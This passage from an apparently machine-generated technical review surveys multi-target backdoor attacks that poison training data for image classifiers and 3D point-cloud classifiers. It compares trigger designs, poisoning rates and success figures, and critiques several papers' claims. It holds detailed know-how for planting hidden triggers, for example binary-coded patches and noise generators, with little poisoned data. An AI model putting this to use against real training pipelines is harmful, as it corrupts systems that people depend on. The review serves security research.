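The ASR is harder to interpret for positive triggers, because some of them would produce the target label even in an unpoisoned model. Yin and colleagues applied noise from one of their generators to two unpoisoned networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and it produced the chosen label in 29.7% and 27.3% of cases. With poisoning, the rate was above 99% for both networks. The backdoor therefore accounts for most of the success, but the ASR alone would overstate its contribution by nearly 30 percentage points.

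### Why true labels make the attack harder

In every column of that table except the last, poisoned samples have false labels. True labels weaken the training signal that teaches the network the trigger. Under cross-entropy, the loss function most classifiers use, the signal on the labelled class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. To illustrate with made-up numbers, a cat image with the trigger and the label "dog" might start at p = 0.01 and produce a signal of 0.99. A dog image with the same trigger and label might already have p = 0.99, which leaves a signal of only 0.01.

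Using several targets adds another difficulty. In the training data, the "dog" trigger appears only on dogs and the "cat" trigger only on cats. We think the network can therefore fit the data without learning to favor a trigger over a conflicting object or to tell the two triggers apart, both of which the attacker needs it to do after training.

PPT's clean-label results show the effect on datasets with many classes, and Yin and colleagues report worse results for older methods. They extended Narcissus and COMBAT, two single-target clean-label attacks, to several targets by generating each class's trigger from a different random seed. The average ASR was 11.13% for Narcissus and 15.3% for COMBAT. Noise triggers made this way vary between images of one class and look alike across classes, so the network has no consistent pattern to link to each label.

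FFCBA, which Yin and colleagues published at the ACM Multimedia conference, tries to make the trigger influence the classifier more than the object in the image does. It trains a generator that takes an image and a class and outputs noise with the features of that class. During poisoning, the attacker adds "dog" noise only to images of dogs and leaves their labels unchanged. After the classifier is trained, the attacker can add the same kind of noise to any image to have it classified as a dog. The paper proposes two ways to train the generator, both of which use a surrogate model trained on clean data.

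In the **Feature-Spanning Backdoor Attack (FSBA)**, the attacker adds exaggerated fine detail from another random image to a picture of a dog, so that the surrogate is less likely to recognise the dog. The generator then learns noise that makes the surrogate classify the altered picture as "dog" again. To succeed, the noise has to outweigh the added detail, which had itself outweighed the dog's natural features. A further loss term makes the noise consistent within the class by pulling the surrogate's internal features for the image towards the average for dogs, and another limits how visible the noise is.

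In the **Feature-Migrating Backdoor Attack (FMBA)**, if the target class is "dog", the generator first learns to make images of every other class look like dogs to the surrogate, which gives it many more images to learn from. It then trains briefly on dog images, because those are the ones the attacker will poison. Yin and colleagues argue that noise strong enough to mask a cat's features should also mask a dog's, because classes with equal numbers of samples have features of similar strength. Their proof relies on assumptions they justify for MNIST and GTSRB, but they test the attack on neither dataset, so the experiments support the method better than the proof does.

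Both versions poison 0.4% of the training set in total. On CIFAR-10, that is 200 images, or 20 per class (our arithmetic). With ResNet-18 as both the surrogate and the victim, the ASR was between 99.3% and 100% on CIFAR-10, Animals90 (90 animal classes) and the 100 ImageNet classes. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.9 points.

FSBA is less effective than FMBA when the attacker guesses the victim model's architecture wrongly. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and a vision transformer, which works quite differently, as the victim, FSBA's ASR on CIFAR-10 dropped to 74.1%, while FMBA reached 99.9%. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend FSBA only when the attacker knows the type of model.

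These results are far better than PPT's clean-label ones, but no independent replication is available. The experiments are also not directly comparable, because Yin and colleagues use pre-trained networks, whereas Huang and Wong train their surrogate from scratch. We think noise designed for the surrogate may transfer more easily to the victim if both start from similar pre-trained features.

### Access, visibility and number of targets

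| Attack | What the attacker needs | Visibility of the trigger | Most targets tested, with ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-N, by Xue, He and colleagues | Some samples and their labels | Visible corner square | 4 in Hou and colleagues' tests; 76–100% |
| Marksman, by Doan and colleagues | Control of training | Faint noise over the whole image | 200; 99.9% at 10% poisoning |
| M-to-N, by Hou and colleagues | Full dataset; labels; three embedding networks | About 1.5 brightness levels per pixel | 5; 95–100% |
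| PPT, by Huang and Wong | Clean dataset; surrogate; labels for the dirty-label version | Faint noise, same limit as Marksman | 200; 22% at 1% poisoning |
| FSBA, by Yin and colleagues | Full dataset; surrogate similar to the victim | Noise over the whole image | 100; above 99% at 0.4% poisoning |
| FMBA, by Yin and colleagues | Full dataset; any surrogate | Noise over the whole image | 100; above 99% at 0.4% poisoning |

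The corner square requires the least from the attacker, but it supports the fewest targets because all its settings lie along a single scale. A pattern spread over thousands of pixels can vary in many more ways. Marksman's near-total failure in Huang and Wong's test shows that this variety is not enough, because the victim also has to learn the patterns from the poisoned samples it receives. PPT and FFCBA make the patterns easier to learn by using features the victim learns from clean data. Schneider and colleagues' binary class codes also cover many classes with little poisoned data.

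The visibility column leaves out false labels, which can also expose an attack. Someone who inspects a dataset may miss faint noise on a picture of a cat but notice that its label is "dog". FFCBA avoids this risk but adds more intense noise than M-to-N. In tests on CIFAR-10 with different weights on the visibility loss, FFCBA's PSNR stayed between 21 and 34 dB, compared with 41 to 46 dB for M-to-N.

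The encodings also differ in how an attacker can use them once the model is deployed. A square could be a sticker on a real object, like the Post-it in *BadNets*, although we think its exact brightness would then depend on the lighting. To add noise computed for a particular image, an attacker needs access to the digital file. Doan and colleagues acknowledge this limit for Marksman and leave physical versions of the attack to future work.

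## How can a thousand target classes be planted with two poisoned images each?

An attacker could target every class of ImageNet-1K by planting 1,000 separate backdoors, each with its own unrelated trigger. Single-target attacks typically poison hundreds of images for one class, so Schneider and colleagues estimate that doing this for every class would mean poisoning more than 10% of the roughly 1.28 million training images. Their own attack, presented at ICLR 2024, achieves an attack success rate (ASR) of 80.1% with two poisoned images per class.

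An attacker can use few poisoned images per class by giving similar classes similar triggers. If the triggers for "cat" and "dog" share parts, a poisoned image labelled "cat" also teaches the network something about the "dog" trigger. The attacker therefore needs a way to measure which classes are similar and a way to encode that similarity in the triggers added to images.

### Turning class features into a binary code

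The attacker measures similarity using a surrogate model, a pretrained ResNet-18. They pass 25 images of each class through it and record the features in the layer just before the class scores. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then compresses these feature vectors to n dimensions, using directions along which the class averages lie far apart compared with the spread of images within each class. Schneider and colleagues use n = 30 throughout.

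In the compressed space, the attacker calculates the mean m(y) of each class y and the centroid c, which is the average of all the class means. Each dimension i then supplies one bit of the class's code:

bᵢ(y) = 1 if mᵢ(y) > cᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The following example uses four classes, three dimensions and made-up numbers.

| Class | Mean, dimension 1 | Mean, dimension 2 | Mean, dimension 3 | Code |
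|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 7 | 2 | 110 |
| Dog | 4 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 4 | 001 |
| Truck | 2 | 2 | 5 | 001 |
| Centroid | 3 | 3 | 3 | |

The codes for "cat" and "dog" differ only in the second bit. When a network learns from poisoned "cat" images to associate a first bit of 1 with animals, it has also learned part of the "dog" trigger.

"Car" and "truck" have different means, but both lie on the same side of the centroid in every dimension, so they get the same code. The poisoned set then contains one trigger with two labels. The network can give a triggered image only one label, so the ASRs for "car" and "truck" add up to at most 100%. Even a perfectly trained backdoor would have an average ASR of no more than 75% over the four classes.

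Schneider and colleagues draw the codes in two ways, both visible to people. The patch version is a black-and-white grid in the top left corner, with an 8 × 8 pixel square for each bit, and it covers 3.8% of the image. The blend version divides the whole image into 30 rectangles, gives each one of two colours according to its bit, and mixes these colours into the image at 20% strength.

The attacker plants the codes by dirty-label poisoning, using the same number of randomly chosen images for every class. The trigger depends only on the target class, unlike the noise in Marksman and PPT, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate anything further for each image.

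### Coded triggers and random ones

For comparison, Schneider and colleagues gave every class a random trigger, a grid of randomly coloured squares with the same size and position as the coded patch. They also made a blended version. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K.

| Poisoned images | Share of training set | Coded patch: ASR | Random patch: ASR | Coded blend: ASR | Random blend: ASR |
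|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

An ASR of 0.1% means the backdoor does not work at all, because a model unaffected by the triggers would score the same. It would give an image the same label whichever of the 1,000 classes the attacker targets, so the label would match the target for exactly one of them (our arithmetic).

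The attack with random patches goes from almost complete failure with five poisoned images per class to complete success with eight. Schneider and colleagues tracked the ASR during training and found that the network learned the random triggers only after about 70 of the 90 planned passes through the data, when it had begun to overfit, or memorise individual training images. Their training procedure stops early when accuracy no longer improves or overfitting begins. If the network has not learned the triggers by then, the attack fails for practically every class. With more poisoned images, the network learns them sooner. We think the jump affects all classes together because the patches share a layout, so a network that can recognise the coloured squares for one class can recognise them for the others.

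The network learns the coded triggers gradually from the start of training. Stopping training early enough to prevent this would also make the classifier much less accurate.

These results undercut the 10% estimate for separate backdoors, because 1,000 random patches worked perfectly with eight poisoned images per class, or 0.62% of the training set in total. The coded patch reduces this to between two and five images per class, depending on how reliable the backdoor must be. This saving is useful but far smaller than the comparison with hundreds of images per class suggests. But in Doan and colleagues' test, separate patches failed on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, although each patch had about 80 times as large a share of the training set (our arithmetic). The all-or-nothing pattern may explain some of this disagreement, because small differences in training could decide whether the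 network learns the patches.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of class similarity from that of a simpler pattern, because the coded patches are black and white and the random ones are coloured. A test with random black-and-white codes would have shown how much each contributes to the advantage.

Neither kind of trigger can be detected by a drop in accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data classified 68.49% of the test images correctly, and the backdoored models scored between 68.51% and 69.78%.

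### Why the coded patch stops short of 100%

Increasing the number of poisoned images from 5,000 to 8,000 raised the coded patch's ASR by only 0.2 points. Schneider and colleagues attribute the ceiling to code collisions and say that 30 bits are too few to distinguish all 1,000 classes. The method deliberately gives similar classes similar codes, and some end up identical. Random codes would almost never collide, because 30 bits allow more than a billion codes. If the collisions came in pairs and explained the whole shortfall, about 86 classes would share a code with another class (our arithmetic).

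The results for individual classes fit this explanation. With 5,000 poisoned images, the median class had an ASR of 100%, but at least one class had an ASR of 0%, as would happen if the network always chose the other label of a colliding pair. With 2,000 images, the median was 98.0% and the mean was 81.0%. An attacker who wants to target one class may therefore have a success rate much higher or lower than the average.

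A longer code would separate more classes, but Schneider and colleagues expect the network to need more poisoned images to learn it. They did not test other lengths.

### From 1,000 classes to 6,000

The team also built three larger datasets from the 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 biggest classes of ImageNet-21K, the full collection from which ImageNet-1K comes, and poisoned 12,000 images in each. The victim was a ResNet-101, and the surrogate was CLIP because no ready-made classifier existed for these sets of classes. We calculated the shares and the numbers per class in the table.

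| Classes | Training images | Poisoned share | Poisoned images per class | Coded patch: ASR | Random patch: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.02 million | 0.40% | 6 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 5.51 million | 0.22% | 3 | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 7.80 million | 0.15% | 2 | 47.31% | 0.02% |

Schneider and colleagues write in their abstract that their attack controls models with up to 6,000 classes while poisoning only 0.15% of the data. At 6,000 classes, more than half of the attempts fail, so the control is not reliable, although the success rate is still far above chance and random patches do not work at all. The strongest result in the table for coded triggers is for 4,000 classes, where three images per class produce an ASR above 90%.

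Since the number of poisoned images is fixed, each class receives fewer of them as the number of classes grows, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes weakens the attack. The ImageNet-1K result with two images per class, 80.1%, suggests that the number of classes matters too, although that experiment used different networks. Poisoning about 0.15% of the data works much better on the smallest dataset than on the largest, so the results so far do not support Schneider and colleagues' expectation that even larger datasets will need a smaller share of poisoned data.

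The 2,000-class result also complicates their explanation of the ceiling. A 30-bit code reached 99.73% there, so 30 bits can distinguish nearly all of 2,000 classes. We think the problem on ImageNet-1K was the particular codes derived from ResNet-18's features, and CLIP's features may separate similar classes better.

### Poisoning one class through the others

Schneider and colleagues' method relies on an effect they call inter-class poison transferability. When the attack becomes more successful on one set of classes, it also becomes more successful on a second set that shares no classes with the first.

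To measure how poisoning some classes affects attacks on others, Schneider and colleagues divided ImageNet-1K into 100 observed classes and 900 others. They put exactly one poisoned image in each observed class and varied the number in the other 900, for totals from about 1,000 to 4,500 poisoned images. As the total rose, the attack success rate (ASR) on the observed classes increased from almost nothing to more than 70%. The ASR did not rise this way with random triggers.

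In a second version, they kept the total at 4,600 poisoned images but placed those outside the observed group in fewer classes.

| Other classes poisoned | Poisoned images in each (our arithmetic) | ASR on the 100 observed classes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 5 | 72.77% |
| 600 | 7.5 | 70.45% |
| 300 | 15 | 71.78% |
| 100 | 45 | 67.72% |

It made little difference how many classes the poisoned images were spread across. Even when only 100 classes were poisoned, each heavily, the network learned to read most of the code, presumably because each bit appears in the codes of many classes.

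Coded triggers help an attacker who cannot choose which images to alter. Someone who takes over expired web domains, for example, gains control of images scattered across thousands of classes, with few in each. Conventional attacks need many compromised images in the target class, whereas coded triggers can use images from every class.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that protecting one class requires protecting the whole dataset. The experiment does not quite establish this, because each observed class still had one poisoned image. They did not test what happens when a defender checks every image labelled with a sensitive class and removes the only poisoned one. The network would then have to respond correctly to a combination of bits that never appeared with that label in training.

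### IU replaces the grid with faint noise

The coded grid is visible in the poisoned images. Yin and colleagues' attack, *SFIBA* and IU all try to target every class less conspicuously. Of the three, IU, which Lin and colleagues published in March 2026, builds most directly on the binary codes.

IU's attacker calculates the codes as before, with 50 bits instead of 30, and then connects the classes in a graph. Two classes are neighbours if their codes differ in fewer than five bits, and the connection is stronger when they differ in fewer:

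w = 0.1^(d/5), where d is the number of differing bits

Identical codes give a weight of 1, one differing bit gives 0.63 and four give 0.16 (our arithmetic). A graph convolutional network, which combines the information at each node with that of its neighbours, takes this graph as input and produces a noise pattern the size of the whole image for each class. The attacker can add that pattern to any image to make the model predict the class. Because neighbours influence each other's output, similar classes tend to receive related patterns.

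The attacker trains the graph network with two losses:

total loss = 0.99 × max(0, p − PSNR) + 0.01 × L(f(x + Tₜ), t)

Tₜ is the noise for target class t, and f is the surrogate, again a ResNet-18. The first loss penalises noise that lowers the PSNR below a threshold p, usually 30 dB. The second rewards noise that makes the surrogate predict the target. Training took 1 hour and 44 minutes on a single high-end GPU.

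At 30 dB, a typical pixel changes by about 8 of 255 brightness levels, compared with about 28 for the blended grid at 19.3 dB (our arithmetic). The noise is fainter than the grid but much stronger than Hou and colleagues' hidden pictures. With the threshold at 26 or 28 dB, the images score worse than the blended grid on two other measures of visual similarity. Lin and colleagues call the triggers imperceptible based on such measures and enlarged examples, but they did not test them on human viewers.

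### IU's results and the 91.3% in its abstract

Lin and colleagues compare IU only with the blended grid. The table adds the patch results from the original paper.

| Poisoned images per class | Share of training set | IU on ResNet-18 | Blended grid | Patch | IU on ResNet-50 | IU on a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | 72.0% | 0.4% | 80.1% | 79.35% | 5.10% |
| 5 | 0.39% | 85.8% | 74.9% | 95.5% | 90.66% | 57.72% |
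| 8 | 0.62% | 93.8% | 92.9% | 95.7% | 93.75% | 75.37% |
| 11 | 0.86% | 94.4% | 94.3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The abstract claims an ASR of "up to 91.3%" and poisoning rates "as low as 0.16%", but these figures come from different experiments. At 0.16%, the ASR on ResNet-18 is 72.0%. The 91.3% comes from experiments in the appendix with 0.62% of the data poisoned and a threshold of 30 dB. The caption of one table with this result gives the rate as 0.062%, which appears to be a typo because another table reports the same ASR and clean accuracy at 0.62%. At 0.62%, the ASR is 93.8% in the main results and 92.7% in a test of code length, so differences of one or two points between IU's results mean little.

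IU's large apparent gain in efficiency depends on the choice of baseline. At two images per class, IU beats the blended grid by more than 70 points, but the visible patch beats IU at every rate for which both have results. The first three blend figures are identical to those of Schneider and colleagues, so Lin and colleagues may have copied them instead of repeating the experiment. IU's main contribution is that it comes within about eight points of the patch at the lowest rate with a much less visible trigger.

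The attack transfers well to ResNet-50, a deeper network from the same family as the surrogate. On the vision transformer it barely works at two images per class, and even at eight it succeeds only three times in four. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the different features the two types of network learn. An attacker who does not know the victim's architecture therefore cannot count on the 72.0%.

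IU's noise is a positive trigger in Huang and Wong's sense, so some of it would probably work on an unpoisoned ResNet-18. Lin and colleagues do not measure how often it would. The 5.10% on the poisoned transformer suggests the effect is small there, but it could be larger when the surrogate and the victim have the same architecture.

### Do the triggers really reinforce one another?

The best evidence for this comes from a test in which Lin and colleagues varied the number of connections in the graph. With 0.62% of the data poisoned and a threshold of 30 dB, the ASR was 15.13% with no connections, 91.3% with the usual limit of five bits and 77.6% with a limit of ten. They attribute the drop at ten bits to interference between too many connected triggers.

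Connections mattered less when the noise was stronger. At 26 dB, unconnected triggers reached 83.9% and connected ones 93.1%, while at 34 dB the figures were 1.1% and 82.0%. This test does not fully show whether connections help the victim transfer what it learns between classes, help the graph network find better noise for each class, or both. Replacing the graph network with two other types, which learn the connection strengths themselves, reduced the ASR to 27.05% and 0.08%, so the result depends heavily on the generator.

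Lin and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. For each target class, they calculate how much its trigger raises the target's score, on average, relative to each of the other K − 1 classes. Their Trigger Separability Index (TSI) is the mean of these gains divided by their standard deviation, and under certain assumptions they derive

ASR ≥ 1 − (K − 1) × exp(−TSI²/2)

For 1,000 classes and the reported TSI of 6.19 at 30 dB, the formula guarantees an ASR above 99.999% (our arithmetic), but the measured ASR is 91.3%. Some classes may have a much lower TSI than the average. The derivation also ignores the true class's lead before the attacker adds the trigger, so a gain for the target class may not change the label. The TSI may still be useful for comparing triggers, but the formula does not predict how often they work.

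With longer codes, the ASR at 0.62% poisoning rose from 83.81% (40 bits) to 92.70% (50 bits) and 95.29% (60 bits), which supports Schneider and colleagues' view that collisions limit the attack. The ASR also varied across classes. In Lin and colleagues' breakdown, it was at least 90% for 814 of the 1,000 classes but below 50% for 45.

On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, IU's ASR was 23.3% at 0.16% poisoning and 72.0% at 0.62%. The higher rate is about 31 poisoned images per class (our arithmetic), yet IU achieved the same ASR on ImageNet-1K with two per class. Lin and colleagues attribute this to ten classes offering too few related triggers to reinforce one another. If so, an attack with only a handful of targets, such as STONE, would gain little from this reinforcement and would have to rely on triggers that are easy to learn separately (our reading).

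## How are backdoors planted in point-cloud models, and which triggers could carry several labels?

A one-to-N attack needs a trigger whose settings the victim network can distinguish. Most candidate triggers come from attacks with a single target class, which insert points, rotate the whole object, bend its surface or make small changes across the entire shape.

Li and colleagues cover the first two operations with one formula. If X is a cloud with one point per row, the poisoned cloud is

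G(X) = (I − D)XA + DB

The matrix A rotates the object, B holds the points of a second object, and D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that marks which original points to replace. If A is the identity matrix I, the object stays where it is and the attack only replaces the marked points with new ones. If D is zero, the attack is a pure rotation.

### Inserting points

Xiang claims the first backdoor attack on point-cloud classifiers, which later papers call PCBA. It inserts a small cluster of points near the object. The cluster can look much the same on every object, whereas deleting or moving existing points would produce a different pattern on each. The cluster can also come from a physical object. In Xiang's example, an autonomous car's classifier mistakes a pedestrian carrying a ball for a car.

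The attacker trains a surrogate model on a small collected dataset to choose where to place the trigger, a cluster of added points. The attacker selects the position closest to objects of the source class where adding one point raises the surrogate's average probability for the target class by at least 0.02. The cluster's radius is chosen so that its points are about as far apart as those of the object, which makes them harder for an anomaly detector to find. The attack success rate was at least 87% across two datasets, three victim architectures and four cluster shapes.

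Xiang found that the attack's success depends mostly on the cluster's position, while its shape mainly helps it avoid detection. This is early support for using position to encode a label. The experiments covered nine pairs of source and target class, each with its own position, but each pair was a separate attack, so no model had to distinguish between the positions.

PointBA-I, the insertion attack by Li and colleagues, is simpler and needs no surrogate. Each cloud is scaled to fit a cube with sides of length 1, and the attack replaces at most 5% of the points with a sphere of radius 0.05 near one corner, at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05). With up to 5% of the training set poisoned, the ASR was between 97.0% and 100% on four networks and three datasets.

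These results conflict with Xiang's claim that the victim will learn the cluster reliably only if the attacker optimises its position. The poisoned samples may explain the difference, because Xiang takes them all from one source class, while Li and colleagues take them from every class except the target. Whether the position must be optimised matters for a one-to-N attack, because an attacker who had to optimise a position for each target could not simply spread the positions as far apart as possible.

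Li and colleagues also varied the sphere's size and position at random, and the ASR of PointBA-I barely changed. This tolerance is useful if the trigger is a real ball, which will never be in exactly the same place twice. But if neighbouring positions were assigned different target labels, we think it could cause the model to confuse them. The test does not show how far the sphere could move and still trigger a backdoor trained with a fixed position, because the attacker also varied the position during training.

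### Rotating or skewing the whole object

Objects in ModelNet all face the same way, so an unusual orientation can serve as a trigger. PointBA-O, the second attack in *PointBA*, rotates each poisoned object by 10° around the z-axis. Its attack success rate was between 93.1% and 100%, slightly below the sphere trigger's on most combinations of network and dataset.

Li and colleagues also tried other angles. The smallest gave an attack success rate of only 27.9%, but about 5° was enough for a high rate. Larger angles made little difference, with rates of 93.6% at 20° and 93.2% at 40°.

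NRBdoor applies what *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (2026) calls a "noisy rotation". In that paper's experiments, it multiplies the coordinates of every point by this matrix:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

This matrix rotates the object and also squeezes and skews it slightly, so it doesn't preserve all lengths and angles as a pure rotation would. The attacker can change each of its nine entries.

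### Deforming the surface

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022) argue that simple triggers are vulnerable to the processing that developers routinely apply to point clouds. Their attack, IRBA ("imperceptible and robust backdoor attack"), uses a weighted local transformation instead. The attacker chooses several anchor points on the object, rotates and scales the cloud around each one, and smoothly blends the results. Gao and colleagues report an attack success rate above 80% in most cases, even after pre-processing. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* tested the attack with 16 anchors and rotations of 5°.

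An attacker can also use a network to generate the deformation. *iBA* (Bian, Tian and Liu, 2024) uses an auto-encoder, which compresses an object and then reconstructs it with small errors that serve as the trigger. These errors depend on the object, so the victim model has to learn their general pattern instead of a fixed shape.

The Affinity Backdoor Attack (ABA), published in 2025, also moves existing points. According to Shan and colleagues, it shifts them along the tangent plane, the flat surface that touches the object at each point. The similarity between the source and target classes guides the changes.

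*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* introduces UAtt3D, an attack that resamples the object's surface to space the points more evenly, which would normally count as an improvement. In the paper's backdoor experiments, UAtt3D poisons 5% of the training set and has one target class. Evenness of spacing looks like a poor way to encode several labels, because the attacker would have to give up some of the uniformity that makes the trigger inconspicuous (our reading).

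### Changing the shape in the frequency domain

IBAPC, by Fan and colleagues, treats the coordinates as a signal on a graph. In the standard form of this technique, each point is linked to its neighbours, and a matrix called the graph Laplacian records the links. Its eigenvectors play the role of frequencies. Some vary slowly over the object and describe its overall form, and others change sharply from point to point and describe fine detail. If U is the matrix of eigenvectors, an attacker can convert the coordinates to frequencies, add a pattern P and convert them back:

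X′ = U(UᵀX + P)

Changing one frequency moves many points a little, so no part of the object stands out.

IBAPC, like Marksman, trains its trigger function together with the victim model. We think this means an update can make two targets' patterns more distinct if the network responds to them similarly. The multi-target version of IBAPC is therefore the closest precedent for what STONE does, but it doesn't show that poisoned data alone would be enough to plant such a backdoor.

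Using fixed spectral patterns in a pure poisoning attack may be difficult. Different objects have different graphs and therefore different eigenvectors, so the same pattern P moves their points in different ways. We think this would make the pattern harder for a victim model to recognise without joint training.

*Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) applies the method to parts of an object. The attack, SPBA, divides the cloud into patches and scores each by curvature, because a small change is harder to see on a complicated surface than on a flat one. It then builds a graph for each high-scoring patch and alters that patch's frequencies. An attacker might be able to encode the target label in the choice of patch, but SPBA already uses that choice to hide the trigger. A flat tabletop may also offer few suitable patches (our reading).

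### Keeping the true labels

The insertion and rotation results above all come from dirty-label poisoning. PointCBA, the clean-label attack by Li and colleagues, adds the sphere only to objects of the target class, without changing their labels. To stop the victim model from relying on the object itself, the attacker first rotates each object by up to 25°, using a search to find the rotation that moves its features furthest from those of other objects in the class, as measured by a clean model. After training, the attacker only needs to add the sphere to trigger the backdoor.

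Against PointNet++ on ModelNet10, the attack success rate was 23.8% without rotation, 40.2% with random rotations and 53.8% with optimised rotations. With optimised rotations, it ranged from 46.8% to 82.5% across all networks and datasets. Shan and colleagues give the range as 45% to 66%, which leaves out the best result, 82.5% for PointNet on ModelNet10.

Either range is far below the dirty-label results, and the attack requires many poisoned samples. In the main experiments, the attacker poisons half of the target class. If ModelNet40's classes were equal in size, doing this for four targets would poison 5% of the whole training set (our arithmetic). The attack is also less effective when the target class is small. The ASR was 23.1% for bathtubs, which make up 2.7% of ModelNet10, and 64.5% for chairs, which make up 22.2%.

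Randomly shifting the sphere lowered PointCBA's ASR to as little as 19.9% but hardly affected PointBA-I. PointCBA's sensitivity to position could help if each position encoded a different label, because a trigger meant for one target would be less likely to activate another. But PointCBA often fails even with one target, so it is a weak basis for an attack with four.

Two other clean-label attacks take different approaches:

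- *Poisoning MorphNet for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack to Point Clouds* presents a network that makes a different trigger for each object. One loss keeps the altered cloud close to the original, and a second makes a recognition model mistake it for the target class. A third discourages isolated points, which denoising would remove.
- PointCBA-S (2025) improves on PointCBA's success rate, according to Shan and colleagues, but works only on certain classes of object.

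The second loss in MorphNet produces a positive trigger, the kind that can cover 100 or more classes on images. Such triggers may not work as well on point clouds. Xiang reports that adversarial changes designed for one point-cloud classifier do not reliably fool another, even if the two differ only in their random starting parameters. This may be because max-pooling selects different critical points in each network. PointCBA transferred somewhat better between classifiers. Data that Li and colleagues poisoned using PointNet++ gave an ASR of 68.1% on PointNet and 60.6% on PointCNN, but only 38.3% on DGCNN.

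Clean-label attacks are also not limited to models that classify single objects. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes one against LiDAR object detection, in which a model has to find and label the objects in a laser scan. A detector also predicts each object's location and size, so the targets of a multi-target attack could include locations and sizes as well as labels.

### STONE's four criteria

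Shan and colleagues compare five existing triggers before choosing one for STONE. A suitable trigger should have explicit, adjustable parameters, work on any class of object, remain inconspicuous when those parameters change, and survive common data augmentation. Augmentation randomly alters the training data, for example by rotating it, to make a model more robust. The table shows how they judged each trigger.

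| Trigger | Explicit parameters | Works on any class | Inconspicuous when varied | Survives augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointBA-I (sphere) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PointBA-O (rotation) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| IRBA (local deformation) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| iBA (auto-encoder) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ABA (class affinity) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the sphere meets every criterion, and each of the others fails exactly one. These are judgements rather than measurements, because Shan and colleagues did not run the five attacks side by side and tested only the sphere with more than one target.

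The verdict on IRBA is the easiest to question. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reports how far several attacks alter a cloud, using the Hausdorff distance, which reflects the worst-placed point, and the Chamfer distance, which averages over all points. It also describes a study in which people saw four clouds at a time and picked the one with the highest quality. We calculated the percentages from the study's counts.

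| Attack | Hausdorff distance × 100 | Chamfer distance × 100 | Picked as best when shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA | 10.64 | 0.46 | Not given |
| PointBA-I | 11.16 | 0.49 | 5.4% |
| IRBA | 8.67 | 2.09 | 4.3% |
| NRBdoor | 4.47 | 0.85 | Not given |
| IBAPC | Not given | Not given | 7.4% |
| UAtt3D | 2.43 | 0.40 | 80.6% |
| Unaltered cloud | – | – | 19.3% |

The sphere does worse than IRBA on the first measure and better on the second, as expected, because the sphere moves a few points a long way while IRBA moves many points slightly. Participants picked the two about equally rarely. They were judging quality rather than looking for tampering, and they preferred UAtt3D's evenly spaced points even to unaltered clouds. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether a suspicious inspector would notice a sphere, but it gives no support for accepting the sphere as inconspicuous while rejecting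 IRBA.

These figures also come from a single setting of each attack, whereas Shan and colleagues' criterion concerns what happens when the setting changes. The sphere in this comparison was in the middle of the cube. A sphere in an empty corner would often be further from the object, which would increase the Hausdorff distance and probably make the sphere easier to see (our reading). Keeping the sphere the same size when it is moved is not enough to keep it inconspicuous.

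Whether iBA's trigger has adjustable parameters depends on what counts as a parameter. Bian and colleagues describe the trigger's intensity as controllable, so an attacker can adjust that. But Shan and colleagues are right that iBA lacks simple coordinates like the sphere's. To attack several targets, an attacker would probably need a separate auto-encoder for each one, or a single auto-encoder that takes the target as an input.

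The criteria leave out whether a trigger survives the removal of stray points, a more obvious threat to an inserted sphere than to a rotation. Shan and colleagues call statistical outlier removal (SOR) the most relevant countermeasure to STONE, yet the only countermeasure in their comparison is augmentation, to which the rival rotation trigger is vulnerable. The criteria also leave out whether a network can tell a trigger's settings apart, which a one-to-N attack depends on. Shan and colleagues examine this for the sphere after choosing it, but not for the triggers they reject.

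### Could rotations or deformations encode the label?

Rotation is a better candidate than the table suggests. A model with the PointBA-O backdoor has to classify an upright object correctly but give the target label to the same object turned by 10°, so it can distinguish orientations 10° apart, at least when every clean object is aligned. If it could do this at other angles too, steps of 10° between −40° and 40° would provide eight triggers, not counting the original orientation (our arithmetic). Li and colleagues used one angle per model, so it is unknown how often a model with several would confuse one target's angle with another's.

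Larger angles are more conspicuous because they move points farther. A rotation by ω moves a point at distance d from the axis by 2d sin(ω/2), which is 0.17d at 10° and 0.68d at 40° (our arithmetic). Turning a round vase around its vertical axis leaves its shape unchanged, so a trigger that uses this axis can't work on it at any angle. Strictly, this kind of rotation therefore fails the "any class" criterion too.

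Augmentation is the main obstacle. If the developers randomly rotate the training data around the trigger's axis, correctly labelled objects appear at all the attacker's angles. In *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, rotation augmentation cut PointBA-O's ASR on DGCNN from 89.83% to 2.66%. But Li and colleagues found that augmentation stopped their attack only when it rotated objects around the z-axis, as the trigger did. They also report comparable success with triggers that rotate around other axes. Shan and colleagues' "No" therefore applies to only one axis. We think an attacker might encode labels as tilts in different directions, so that the backdoor survives augmentation that only turns objects around the vertical axis.

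Rotation would be harder to use as a trigger in real scans. Cars on a slope and half-fallen chairs already appear at odd angles, so clean data would contain many objects that match the trigger by accident but have the correct label. A sphere of points in a fixed position beside the object is much less likely to occur by chance.

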